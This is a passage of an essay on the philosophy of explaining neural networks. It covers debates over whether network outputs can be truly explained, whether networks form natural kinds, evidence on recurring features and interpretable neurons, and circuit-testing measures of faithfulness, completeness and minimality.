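If the sixteen numbers are our explanation of which applications the network approves, replacing them with the rule "*a*, or exactly one of *b* and *c*" gives a partial interpretation, because we are still explaining the same fact. A total interpretation changes the fact being explained as well as the explanation. For example, an explanation might show that some variable *v* matters to the classification of breast tissue. If somebody finds out that *v* stands for tissue that looks white on the image, and we replace *v* with "white tissue" throughout the explanation, we are now explaining a fact about white tissue.

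An interpretation is local if it covers only some of the cases that the original explanation covered, and otherwise global. The small network approves every applicant with *a* = 1, and this local interpretation is much simpler than the full rule. Erasmus and colleagues give the example of a network that has learned to output the absolute value of a number, |*x*|, which is just *x* for positive inputs.

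Finally, an interpretation can be approximative or isomorphic. In an approximation, a simpler function *g* stands in for the network's function *f*, and we measure the error, for instance by adding up (*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*))² over all inputs. If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, "approve if *a*" has a total error of 2 over the eight applications. An isomorphic interpretation has no error and changes only the form, for example from a list of weights to a tree of yes-or-no questions. The form matters because a person may understand one version but not an exact equivalent, just as she may understand a sentence but not its translation into a language she can't read.

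Explanations of networks are often both local and approximate. The popular method LIME, for example, fits a simple model to a network's behaviour near a single input. A decision tree can imitate a network as closely as we like, but for useful networks the tree tends to become very large, and it may then be no easier to understand than the network's weights.

Erasmus and colleagues' theory has trouble with approximations. They hold that an explanation must fit the world accurately, and they also want an interpretation to produce a new explanation. But the rule "approve if *a*" is false of the small network. Páez points out in *Axe the X in XAI* that surrogate models can't count as explanations if explanations must be true. The best repair is probably to say something true about the approximation, namely that the network always approves when *a* is 1, and that the rule is wrong half the time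 when *a* is 0. This is less convenient than the rule alone, but it makes clear that *a* isn't the only input that matters.

### Counting premises

Erasmus and colleagues left out Kitcher, for whom explaining means deriving as many conclusions as possible from as few patterns of argument as possible. Prasetya, in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, accepts the indefeasibility thesis for the other four models but argues that it fails for Kitcher's. An explanation that needs more kinds of premises to reach the same conclusions unifies less, so on Kitcher's account this added complexity makes it less of an explanation.

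Prasetya applies this to the mammogram network. The network's pattern of argument is suitably strict, because only pixel values can fill its blanks. But the pattern covers only pictures of breast tissue, and Prasetya counts the information about each weight as a separate premise. He doubts that joining these premises with "and" and calling the result a single premise would convince anyone. He concludes that we should ask in what sense a network is explainable, since it may be explainable in Hempel's sense but not in Kitcher's.

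Erasmus and Brunet (2022), in *Interpretability and Unification*, agree with that last point but defend their thesis. They argue that a derivation from a less unifying set of patterns is still an explanation, though it may advance our understanding less. They add that Kitcher's theory is about whole bodies of knowledge, and that neural network research has widely used patterns. For example, researchers train very different networks with the same procedure, and the mammogram network's 18-layer design can also sort photographs into more than 1000 categories.

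Their first reply concedes too much. Kitcher ruled out explaining a flagpole's height by its shadow because the derivation doesn't belong to the set of patterns that unifies best. If derivations from worse sets also count as explanations, then so does the shadow derivation, and Kitcher's theory loses the ability to rule it out, which was one of its main attractions.

A better reply would question how Prasetya counts. A single strict pattern can cover every hidden unit in a network of any size, and it applies to loan decisions as well as mammograms. The weights could fill the pattern's blanks, as the masses and positions of particular bodies do in Prasetya's own account of Newton's mechanics. A star cluster has a great many masses, and that doesn't count against Newton's mechanics. Prasetya could still object that millions of weights remain as brute facts. He allows that the verdict would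 change if a small set of principles implied the weights, so a good theory of training might make networks explainable even in Kitcher's sense.

### Trivial or false

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez argues that the thesis of Erasmus and colleagues is either trivial or false. It is trivial if an explanation is whatever produces an output, known or unknown, because every output then has one. It is false if an explanation is a true description of what produced the output, because nobody can always give such a description for a deep network.

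Erasmus and colleagues have already said that they mean descriptions, so the question is whether anybody can write a true one. Páez gives several reasons to think not. (He also denies that a list of weights could be a law, which is partly a question about natural kinds.)

He argues that no type of input always produces the correct decision. This would matter if we were explaining why the network is right, but a deductive explanation of a decision only has to show why the network made it. If the mammogram network misclassifies fatty tissue as dense, its weights and the image determine that mistake just as they would determine a correct answer.

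He also argues that we can't understand how the inputs relate to the output, because networks are nonlinear, meaning that the effect of one input can depend on all the others. In the small network, for example, if *a* is 0, changing *b* from 0 to 1 gets the applicant approved when *c* is 0 and refused when *c* is 1. This description is true and not hard to follow, so nonlinearity alone doesn't rule one out. Nobody may be able to take in such a description of a network with thousands of interacting inputs, but Erasmus and colleagues concede that failure of understanding.

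### Somebody has the file

In his most technical argument, Páez argues that we can't tell whether a description of a deep network's inner steps is true, because deep networks aren't identifiable. A model is identifiable if enough training data would rule out every setting of its weights except one. In a deep network, many settings fit the data equally well, so Páez infers that we can't verify which of many equivalent models produced an output. He says the true description exists but is "forever inaccessible to human subjects".

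This goes wrong for the small network. As we saw, a network with different hidden units can produce the same final sum for every application. Swapping h2 and h3 along with their final weights also leaves every sum unchanged. The eight verdicts cover every possible application, so someone who sees only the verdicts can't tell these networks apart, though she could do so immediately by opening the file.

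Identifiability concerns what we can infer from data, and it is a serious limit when we study a brain or a climate, because we have no record of the equations that govern it. A trained network is unusual because its owner has an exact record of every number that affects its calculations. The computer has to calculate the value of every hidden unit to produce an output, and the people who run it can save those values, although Páez says that there is no direct access to the hidden layers.

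Páez's argument does hold for outsiders, though. A refused applicant doesn't have the bank's file, and a customer may only be able to send inputs to a company's network and read its outputs. Räz distinguishes these situations by the information available to the explainer. An explainer who has only inputs and outputs can describe the network's behaviour. With the weights, they can also explain an output by the steps that led to it, and if they know how the developers trained the network, they can try to explain why it has those weights. Whether someone can give a true explanation therefore depends partly on the information they have, regardless of their intelligence.

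Lacking a readable description of a network's steps is a different problem from not knowing its weights. Even the owner, who has the weights, may struggle to find such a description, since the weights don't include one.

### Does one number cause another?

Páez dismisses both causal and mechanistic explanations. He argues that the units pass each other numbers, which don't cause anything, so talk of signals and neurons is only an analogy. A computer chip contains real causes, but he thinks we have no way to match them with the mathematical operations. He adds, citing the philosopher Juan Durán, that each run of a program involves different physical elements.

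The number 2 causes nothing, but a bank's computer that refused an applicant is a physical machine, and its memory was in a state that stood for h2 = 2 shortly before it printed "refuse". Engineers designed the machine so that they could match such states with numbers, and programmers rely on the match whenever they pause a program to look up the value of a variable. It also doesn't matter much that different runs use different parts of the memory. Two windows can break because of two different cannonballs, and both breakages have causes.

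We can also interfere with a calculation while it is running. Take the refused applicant with *a* = 0, *b* = 1 and *c* = 1, whose final sum is 0 + 2 − 2·1 = 0. If we set h3 to 0 before the machine computes the sum, the sum becomes 2 and the machine approves her. If we change the stored date of her application, the decision stays the same. The change to h3 carries through to the result without further intervention, which is roughly what Salmon meant by a mark. The experiment also shows that h3 affected the decision and the date didn't, a kind of distinction Salmon's theory had trouble with.

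This answers Páez's claim that the causal talk is mere analogy, at least for a particular run on a particular machine. It doesn't make every such experiment informative. By setting h3 to 0, we learned how the machine combines its numbers, but no application could give h2 = 2 together with h3 = 0, since h3 is 1 whenever *b* and *c* are both 1. If we set h1 to 1 instead, the sum becomes 1 and she is also approved, but an applicant with three 1s would produce this state.

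Páez suggests that Erasmus and colleagues would have done better with a theory like James Woodward's, in which an explanation shows how the outcome would have changed if other things had been different. They had set it aside because its criteria for a good explanation include how deep or satisfying the explanation is. Setting it aside seems unnecessary, because one can ask whether h3 made a difference without asking whether the answer satisfies anybody.

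### Machines and functions

Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, agrees with Páez that a learned system is an abstract object and that, strictly speaking, it contains no causes. We define and analyse such systems mathematically, as functions from inputs to outputs. They are also software, and the same program can run on many machines, so it can't be identical to the events in any one of them. A program also specifies what a machine should do, and the machine can fail to do it, for instance when its hardware malfunctions.

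Buijsman still thinks explanation is possible. Mathematics has explanations too, and he thinks they can work by showing what depends on what. But mathematical truths couldn't have been otherwise, so to say what would follow if 2 + 2 were 5, we have to consider impossible situations. He borrows a theory that ranks these by how similar they are to the actual one. For learned systems, we rarely need to consider impossible situations, because we can find out what the output would be for another input by running the program on it, as long as there are no bugs or faults.

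We can also ask how the function depends on its training. Some face recognition systems were far less accurate for people with darker skin than for those with lighter skin. Their training data had been mostly light-skinned faces, and the gap shrank considerably when developers made the data more representative. The training data therefore explains why the gap was large rather than small, and we can give this explanation without describing hidden units.

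Páez and Buijsman are right about the function a network computes, but for the machine that computes it, Erasmus and colleagues are right. Arithmetic explains why the network's function gives "refuse" for the answers 0, 1 and 1. To explain why the bank's computer printed "refuse" on a certain day, we also need the premise that it was working properly. If a fault had changed one of the stored weights, the arithmetic would still be correct, but it would explain a verdict the computer didn't print. So the causal account is fuller when the question is about an event, as most applicants' questions are.

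If this is right, Páez's dilemma fails for single outputs, because anyone who has the weights and the input can write a true account of why a properly working network gave its output. The dilemma is more troubling for the statistical explanation of a network's accuracy, because nobody yet knows what that explanation should contain.

### "True enough"

Páez again proposes replacing explanation with understanding, which he now defines by success in using what one knows. This includes answering what-if questions, repairing a system, profiting from it and gaming it. Surrogate models help people do these things, and he accepts that such models are false, calling them "true enough", a phrase he borrows from Elgin. How close to the truth a surrogate must be depends on its purpose, so a scientist may need a detailed one while another user can manage with a small decision tree.

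Will Fleisher made a similar case in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022). Critics had complained that surrogate models provide only rationalizations, because a surrogate works quite differently from the system it is meant to explain. Fleisher answered that idealized models in science also misrepresent their targets, yet scientists gain genuine understanding from them.

The comparison with science is fair, but it doesn't justify every surrogate. A gas model can treat molecules as points without size because, for many purposes, their size makes almost no difference to the pressure. The rule "Approve if *a*" leaves out *b* and *c*, which decide the outcome for half of all applicants. Strevens would call the gas model a good idealization and the rule a bad one. Fleisher's argument shows that falsehood alone isn't enough reason to reject a surrogate, but a surrogate is acceptable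 only if what it leaves out makes little difference to the question at hand.

One of Páez's examples doesn't support him. He describes lists of if-then rules that predict stroke risk about as well as some much more complex models and are as easy for doctors to use as ordinary medical scoring systems. But these lists make their own predictions from patients' data rather than imitating another model, so a doctor who understands one has learned nothing about how a complex model works.

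He also claims that using a surrogate correctly shows that one understands the original, but this can't be true in general. Someone could apply "approve if *a*" flawlessly and still wrongly tell our refused applicant that her answers to *b* and *c* didn't affect the decision. Understanding the network requires getting the network's own behaviour right. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's test would reveal this mistake because it counts correct what-if answers about the target.

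Páez rejects their requirement that the answers be true, arguing that many statements about what would have happened can't be verified. This worry is reasonable for the climate or the economy but has much less force for a trained network. We can usually change the network's input and see what it does, so the requirement is easier to enforce there than almost anywhere in natural science.

An alternative to building a surrogate is to tell people which change to their input would have produced a different output. Páez objects, citing user studies, that this tells them how to get another result but not why it would occur. The applicant who hears "you would have been approved if *c* had been 0" doesn't learn the rule, but that statement is true and "approve if *a*" is not.

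His other, stronger objection is that these statements usually assume everything else stays the same, which in life it often doesn't. A person who changes jobs to earn more also loses her record of long employment, which may count against her in the bank's network. So the statement "with a higher income you would have been approved" can be correct about the network and still be poor advice.

### Two ways to lose objectivity

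Räz sees two threats to the objectivity of explanations. The first, as we saw, is that making an account easier to grasp means giving up some truth. The second is that explanations become subjective if what counts as an explanation depends on what each individual can grasp.

He thinks science limits this subjectivity because a community, not each reader, decides whether an account is intelligible. The community can be divided or mistaken, but its judgment doesn't change with one person's mood. Relying on a community works less well when networks make decisions about the general public, since an applicant can't be expected to accept an explanation just because computer scientists find it clear.

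One solution would be to give her a simplified version of the experts' account. Räz points out that this version may mislead her if nobody tells her how it differs from the full one, but that explaining every difference would again give her more than she can take in. He suggests that an expert could guide her through the differences that matter for her purposes, and admits that this takes far more work than giving everyone the same summary.

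Idealization also affects the theories that experts make for each other. Mathematicians have proved that a neural network can approximate any function in a very broad class as closely as we like. But some early proofs used networks whose number of weights grew exponentially with the size of the input, and the theorem doesn't show that ordinary training would find suitable weights. Räz regards such results as explanations of how networks could do what they do. They don't yet explain how the networks in use do it. The error comes only from treating a result about an idealized network as if it described a real one.

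Räz also applies the requirement of truth to the network itself. Rudin, who rejects surrogates because they are never fully faithful, wants developers to replace opaque models with ones that people can read directly. Räz agrees where the readable model predicts equally well, as recent results suggest it often can for data in tables. Where it predicts less well, he notes that the account of the model is exact but the model itself captures less of what is true about the world. A doctor might reasonably prefer an imperfect account of a network that finds more of the tumours.

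## 2020 to 2026: where the comparison with natural kinds fails

If a hospital replaces its network for finding tumours with a newer one, somebody has to explain the new one from scratch. A chemist who opens a new bottle of ethanol can rely on what she learned from the old one, such as its boiling point of 78 degrees Celsius, because both bottles contain the same kind of stuff. Philosophers call such groupings natural kinds. Erasmus and colleagues thought we could explain a network much as we explain anything else in science. One way to test that comparison is to ask whether networks, or parts of them, form natural kinds too.

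### What a kind is for

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) lists what philosophers often expect of a natural kind. Its members share natural properties, we can infer from some members to others, and, more controversially, the kind takes part in laws of nature. These conditions aren't sufficient. White things share a property, but they don't form a kind, as John Stuart Mill remarked. Some philosophers add that nature must draw sharp lines between kinds, as it does between chlorine and argon, since no atom has between 17 and 18 protons.

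Laws must be stated in general terms, and many of those terms name kinds. "Ethanol boils at 78 degrees at normal pressure" is a plausible law. "Every liquid on this shelf boils at 78 degrees" may be just as true today, but it gives us no reason to expect the next liquid added to the shelf to boil at 78 degrees.

Networks are man-made, but that alone doesn't rule them out as natural kinds. Vitamin C from a factory belongs to the same kind as vitamin C from an orange. Rutherfordium, an element that physicists have to make, is also a good candidate. Bismuth germanate, an entirely synthetic crystal used in particle detectors, is a less certain case according to the encyclopedia.

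The philosopher Richard Boyd described a kind as a cluster of properties that keep occurring together because some mechanism holds them together. This fits biology better than sharp lines between kinds do. Tigers have stripes and four legs and eat meat, but an albino tiger with three legs is still a tiger. These properties cluster because tigers share ancestors, breed with one another and develop in similar ways, which is also why we can learn about one tiger by studying another. No such mechanism makes the members of Hempel's school board bald, so we can't predict from their baldness whether a new member will be bald.

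For networks, the obvious mechanism is training. If similar data and procedures reliably produce the same cluster of properties, the resulting networks are a kind on Boyd's account, even though engineers built them.

### A list of particular facts

Páez thinks that trained models are too particular to be compared with natural kinds. He argues that a description of a model is a long conjunction of singular sentences: this weight is 0.3, that one is −1.2, and so on. Hempel had denied that such conjunctions could be laws, because laws are "not just conveniently telescoped summaries of finite sets of data". Páez adds that a trained model is a custom-made artefact with a single purpose, and that its weights reflect whatever happened to be in its training data.

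The small loan network shows where this goes wrong. Suppose we let applicants answer with fractions. Someone with *a* = 0, *b* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.4 gets h2 = 1.3 and h3 = 0.3, so the final sum is 1.3 − 0.6 = 0.7, and the network refuses her. If *c* were 0.1, h2 would be 1 and h3 would be 0, and the network would approve her. The sixteen numbers and the instructions for combining them determine the verdict in infinitely many such cases, including ones nobody has tried, which a summary of past verdicts couldn't do.

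Earlier in the same chapter, Páez writes that models resemble laws of nature more than singular facts, because they cover infinitely many pairs of inputs and outputs. Both remarks are partly true. Each weight is a singular fact about the program, but together the weights fix a general rule. That rule can be stated without referring to any particular machine, because it holds for every working computer that runs a copy of the program.

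It still covers only one artefact and its copies. Similarly, the rule that a dropped stone falls 4.9 metres in its first second supports what-if claims about stones that nobody will drop, but only near the surface of the Earth. On the Moon the figure is about 0.8 metres. Newton's theory covers both places because it uses mass and distance, which apply to both. If the developers of the mammogram network trained it again from a different random start, we could infer nothing from the old weights about how the new network classifies an image. To cover both networks, we would need a general term that applies across networks, as "mass" applies to both planets and moons.

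So Páez is right that a list of weights lacks the scope of a law of physics, though it does more than summarize data. This narrower scope matters little for explaining a single verdict, because in the earlier derivation of a refusal, the weights were among the particular conditions and the law was about working computers. It matters much more to anyone who hopes that explaining one network will help explain the next.

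He also objects that the features used to train a model need not correspond to natural kinds. A bank may use income, age, credit history and family size, which make sense together only in lending. He grants that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is probably an exception, because its inputs are sequences of amino acids, and one molecule of glycine is like any other.

Here "feature" means a variable in the data, but researchers who look inside networks often use it for an internal pattern. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) separate the two using terms from the philosophy of mind. The "content" is what a pattern represents, such as a curve, and the "vehicle" is the part of the network that represents it. The contents can be natural kinds when the vehicles aren't. For example, two networks might represent glycine with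 parts that have nothing else in common. Conversely, "a curve that bends to the left" is hardly a kind in physics, but the parts that detect such curves might form a natural kind if training repeatedly produced them.

### A periodic table of features

In 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues proposed in *Zoom In* that analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks. They called this claim universality and presented it as speculative. They had found curve-detecting units in several image networks with different designs. They suggested that researchers might one day draw up a periodic table of visual features if universality held widely, but should otherwise focus on a few networks that matter to society.

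A curve detector would fit Boyd's account well. It responds to curves at a certain angle, takes input from earlier units that detect short lines, and feeds into later units that detect circles. Someone who found the first property in a new network could then expect the other two.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed more broadly that networks trained on different data, even pictures in one case and text in another, are converging on the same statistical model of reality. To test this, they took around a thousand pictures with captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly, and for each caption, the ten others that a language model represented most similarly. They then measured what fraction of the ten matched. Better language models agreed more with the vision model. The best scores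 were well above the roughly 0.01 expected by chance, but reached only about 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 was noise or a real difference between the models.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that larger networks can get higher similarity scores merely because they are larger. Correcting for this removed most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of items, but the networks still matched in which items were close neighbours.

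Even perfect agreement of this sort wouldn't give us a periodic table, because networks can agree in this way without sharing parts. Two maps can agree about which towns are near each other and use different symbols. We can explain a network by its parts and carry the explanation over to another network only if the parts recur.

### Do the parts recur?

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee and colleagues compared five language models of the same design that had started training from different random weights. They ran 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) through the models and looked for neurons in different models that consistently responded to the same text. Only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons had such counterparts.

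This would be less damaging if the real units were patterns spread over many neurons. Researchers usually look for such patterns with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a long list of patterns, called a dictionary, and rebuilds each state of the original network from a few of them. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, an AI company, applied this method to small language models in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). The patterns they found in different models were mostly similar, and resembled one another more than they resembled the neurons of their own model, which is evidence for universality, at least in small models.

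But dictionaries can differ even when they are trained on the same model. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared dictionaries trained on the same network and text, with only the random starting values changed. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 entries, trained on part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 per cent of their features. An older type of sparse autoencoder was more consistent. Since the network was the same every time, this result casts doubt on the tool more than on universality. We shouldn't publish a catalogue of the network's features yet, though the result doesn't show that it has none.

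The number of entries a researcher chooses for a dictionary also affects which units she finds, whereas a chemist who separates water gets hydrogen and oxygen whatever the size of her flask. Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, moved entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some of these entries improved the smaller dictionary, so it had been missing something. They also found that entries in a large dictionary often break down into simpler ones. A feature for Einstein, for example, broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

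Williams and colleagues don't think this is necessarily a failure. They question the assumption that a network has a single true decomposition and recommend judging each decomposition by how well it helps people predict, control and understand the network for a given purpose. The philosopher John Dupré defends a similar view of nature as a whole. In his example, biologists and gardeners draw the boundaries of "lily" differently, and he holds that both classifications pick out real similarities.

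This answers Leask and colleagues well, because one researcher may need "Einstein" and another "scientist". It works less well against Paulo and Belrose. A gardener and a botanist sort plants differently because they have different purposes, but the two dictionaries differed only in their random starting values, so no difference in purpose explains why one contains a feature that the other lacks.

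Dictionaries can find readable features even in untrained networks with random weights. A feature found in two trained networks may therefore reflect patterns in the text that both received rather than anything that both learned to do.

### Cammarata returns to neurons

Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, now thinks the field gave up on neurons too early. In October 2026, he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons in modern networks have a single recognizable function, though he calls this a working hypothesis.

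Researchers had turned to dictionaries partly because of a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which unrelated concepts share a neuron because the network has too few. If so, the combinations are arbitrary, and studying neurons one by one is hopeless. Cammarata now says this neuron detects V-shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that it also responds to foxes' faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction.

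His better evidence comes from training new versions of the network. In the last layer of the original, he and his colleagues had found almost no neurons they could easily interpret. With a changed design but the same size and training data, he puts the share of interpretable neurons at 99 to 100 per cent. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He reports that a small network has one neuron for many sorts of car, while larger ones have separate neurons for particular sorts. This is evidence against the idea that lack of room causes arbitrary mixing, because the smallest networks should then have been the most jumbled.

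The figures for language models are rougher. Each neuron can take positive or negative values, and Cammarata counts the two directions, or "poles", separately. In a preliminary audit of the model Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. He attributes most of the apparent mixing to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron grows offshoots during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

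Cammarata himself says these percentages depend on what counts as one job. They change, for example, with the weight given to a neuron's weak responses. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he could interpret only 1.7 per cent of the neurons in the older model GPT-2 XL in 2023, and now finds one main meaning in about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500. A sample of that size is accurate to about four percentage points, so sampling error can't explain the rise, but a looser criterion could explain part of it. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi admires the work but also warns that 1.7 and 90 per cent are not directly comparable. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, complained that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of Cammarata's examples still look mixed.

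In reply to such doubts, Cammarata argues that people often call a neuron mixed because they haven't found the right explanation yet. That is fair, but people can also call a neuron unmixed by mistake, just as they once took jade for a single mineral when it is two. An ingenious observer can find a phrase to cover almost any collection of examples, so we need to know whether the phrase predicts new ones.

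Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others tested this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in a single model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A second model, given only a description, could tell text that made the neuron fire from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. It could also write new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. This is better evidence than a plausible label, although random text is an easy comparison. Someone who thought the cat-and-car neuron detected animals would also do quite well at telling pictures that made it fire from random ones. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely mixed.

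They also switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron responses at each step, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. This suggests a reader could ignore most of the network at any moment. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same rise in error in 23 open models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest.

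None of these figures measures whether the parts recur across networks. Every neuron in two networks could have a single clear function even if the networks shared no functions. Cammarata's results with networks of different sizes are more relevant, because the replacement of a general car neuron by several specific ones resembles the division of a genus into species. The "do it yourself" neuron is less encouraging, because its responses are linked by the history of one neuron in one training run. If another run would produce a different set of responses, understanding this neuron won't help us understand the next network.

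A science of networks might not need recurring parts. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* describes how people built steam engines before they understood them, and how the effort to understand them led to thermodynamics. One law of thermodynamics implies that a heat engine taking in heat at 500 kelvin and releasing it at 300 can turn at most 40 per cent of that heat into work. The law is stated in terms of heat and temperature, so it applies whatever parts the engine has. Researchers have found regular relationships between a language model's error and its size, its data and the computing power used in training. These may explain why a larger model usually predicts better, but they can't explain why a model refused a particular applicant.

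### Easier than a brain

The lack of established kinds is a bigger problem for comprehension than for completeness. A chemist who hears "ethanol" can recall dozens of facts that she needn't check again, so a short explanation can be enough for her. Someone explaining a network has few such words, and companies often replace their models. A complete account of one verdict is unaffected, since it uses that network's own weights.

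Networks also have advantages over natural objects, including that their owners have an exact record of every weight. Biologists have had a wiring diagram of a worm with 302 nerve cells since 1986, but it doesn't show how strongly each cell affects the next. Having every weight supports the standard of completeness but doesn't help comprehension much. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) says that a complete mathematical description of a language model would be useless on its own for explaining what the model does in a particular situation.

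They put more hope in changing parts of the network and watching what happens. Neuroscientists do this with drugs, with light and by removing genes. In a network, a researcher can change a single value, as we did with h3, and leave everything else alone. Researchers need to make such changes because finding information in a network doesn't show that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner imagine throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments might work out the word from the ripples, even though the pond makes no use of that information.

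Such experiments help with completeness in Craver and Kaplan's sense, since they separate relevant factors from irrelevant ones. But there are too many combinations to test them all, since even forty parts that can each be on or off allow more than a trillion. Testing parts one at a time isn't enough, as we saw with *b* and *c* in the loan network. Nanda similarly worries that a neuron that detects pointed objects might do something quite different when it fires together with another. He doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete picture.

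Researchers can also rerun a network on the same input, or on an input with one change. If they fix the random choices and the order of the arithmetic, the same input gives the same result each time. This favours judging explanations by comprehension, if comprehension is treated as an ability and not a feeling, because an examiner can check people's answers to what-if questions by running the network. Researchers can also repeat the training, as Cammarata did with InceptionV1, whereas biologists can't rerun evolution to see whether tigers would evolve again. For the largest models, though, another training run costs too much to be a routine experiment.

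All of this requires access to the network. Goodfire's published tests use models that outsiders can download. testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the big AI companies knows whether the same methods work on models whose designs those companies keep secret, though some of the methods probably do.

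## 2018 to 2026: how researchers measure completeness inside a network

Researchers who have a network's weights can test an explanation on the network itself. If the explanation is that a few parts produce a certain behaviour, researchers can disable all the other parts and check whether the network still behaves that way. These tests score completeness, which philosophers had only defined in words.

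In *Explaining Explanations*, Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) distinguished an explanation's interpretability from its completeness. An explanation is interpretable if it is simple enough for a person to follow and uses words that mean something to that person. It is more complete if people can use it to anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. They wrote that a neural network can be explained with perfect completeness by revealing all its parameters and operations. For ResNet, a popular design for classifying images, that would mean revealing about 50 million parameters and the roughly ten billion operations it performs on a single picture.

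Craver and Kaplan wouldn't call that list a complete explanation of one output, because it includes operations that made no difference to it. Gilpin and colleagues' measure doesn't distinguish explanations that fail to predict behaviour because they are false from those that fail because they don't cover the case. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) reports that Kulesza and colleagues had already separated these in 2013, as soundness ("nothing but the truth") and completeness ("the whole truth"). For the small loan network, "it approves everyone with *a* = 1" is sound but incomplete. "It approves people with *a* = 1 and refuses everyone else" covers every applicant but is wrong about two of the eight.

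In 2020, Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg also distinguished plausibility from faithfulness. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They warned researchers not to measure faithfulness by asking people how good an explanation looks. Gilpin and colleagues pass on a similar warning that, because people prefer simple explanations, researchers who rely on their ratings may build persuasive systems instead of transparent ones. Hempel distrusted the feeling of understanding for much the same reason.

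### Disabling everything else

The small network can show how the tests work. It approves an applicant with the answers 1, 0 and 1, and another with 1, 1 and 0. In both cases, h1 and h2 each contribute 1 to the final sum of 2, and h3 is 0. Suppose someone claims that h1 alone is responsible for these two approvals. Researchers would call h1 her proposed circuit for this behaviour.

To check, we set h2 and h3 to 0. The sum falls to 1, which is still enough, so the circuit alone does as well as the whole network. This makes it faithful, in one sense of the word. But the claim leaves out h2, which would also have been enough by itself. If we disable h1 as well, the circuit has no parts left, so its sum is 0 and both applicants fail, whereas the full network without h1 still has h2 and approves both. A complete circuit would still do as well as the network whichever of the circuit's parts we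 disabled in both.

Adding h2 to the circuit solves this. Adding h3 too would be pointless, because its value is 0 for both applicants and disabling it changes nothing. A minimal circuit contains no such parts. Disabling parts one at a time isn't a reliable way to find them, because disabling h1 alone doesn't change the verdict either. Its contribution shows only when h2 is also disabled.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues turned these ideas into formulas in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). In the formulas, M is the whole model, C is the circuit, and F is the average performance on the task. K is a set of parts to disable, v is a single part, and C∖K is the circuit without K.

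- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- Completeness: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every set K of parts in the circuit.
- Minimality: for every part v in the circuit there should be some K for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

### Mary, John and 26 attention heads

Wang and colleagues applied the tests to GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. They wanted to know how it picks the right name to continue a sentence. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary".

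The circuit that Wang and colleagues found uses 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which are components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Some heads detect that a name has occurred twice. Others pass on the position of the repeated name, which keeps a third group from attending to it. The third group then copies the remaining name to the output. A person could follow the same procedure by listing the names, crossing out the one that occurs twice, and saying the other.

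The researchers used the difference between the model's scores for the two names as F. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. To disable a head, they replaced its output with its average over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. This keeps the grammar but removes the information about which name occurs twice. They didn't set the output to zero because later parts of the model may depend on the head's usual output.

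The circuit's average score differed from the model's by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of the performance. Completeness was harder to check because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. When the researchers disabled random subsets, or whole groups of heads with the same function, the scores of the circuit and the model stayed close. They then added heads to K one at a time to make the gap as wide as possible, which produced gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's entire score. Every head passed the minimality test, although the smallest effects were only about 1 per cent of the original score.

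One cause of the difficulty is that the model has backup heads. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the heads that normally copy the name, performance dropped by only 5 per cent because the backups took over. So a researcher can't conclude that a part was unused just because disabling it changed little.

The spares also show why a faithfulness score isn't enough. The researchers compared their circuit with a simpler one that left out the spares and some heads that work against the right answer. The simpler circuit was more faithful, with a gap of 0.1 against the full circuit's 0.46, but disabling random parts of it quickly showed that it was incomplete.

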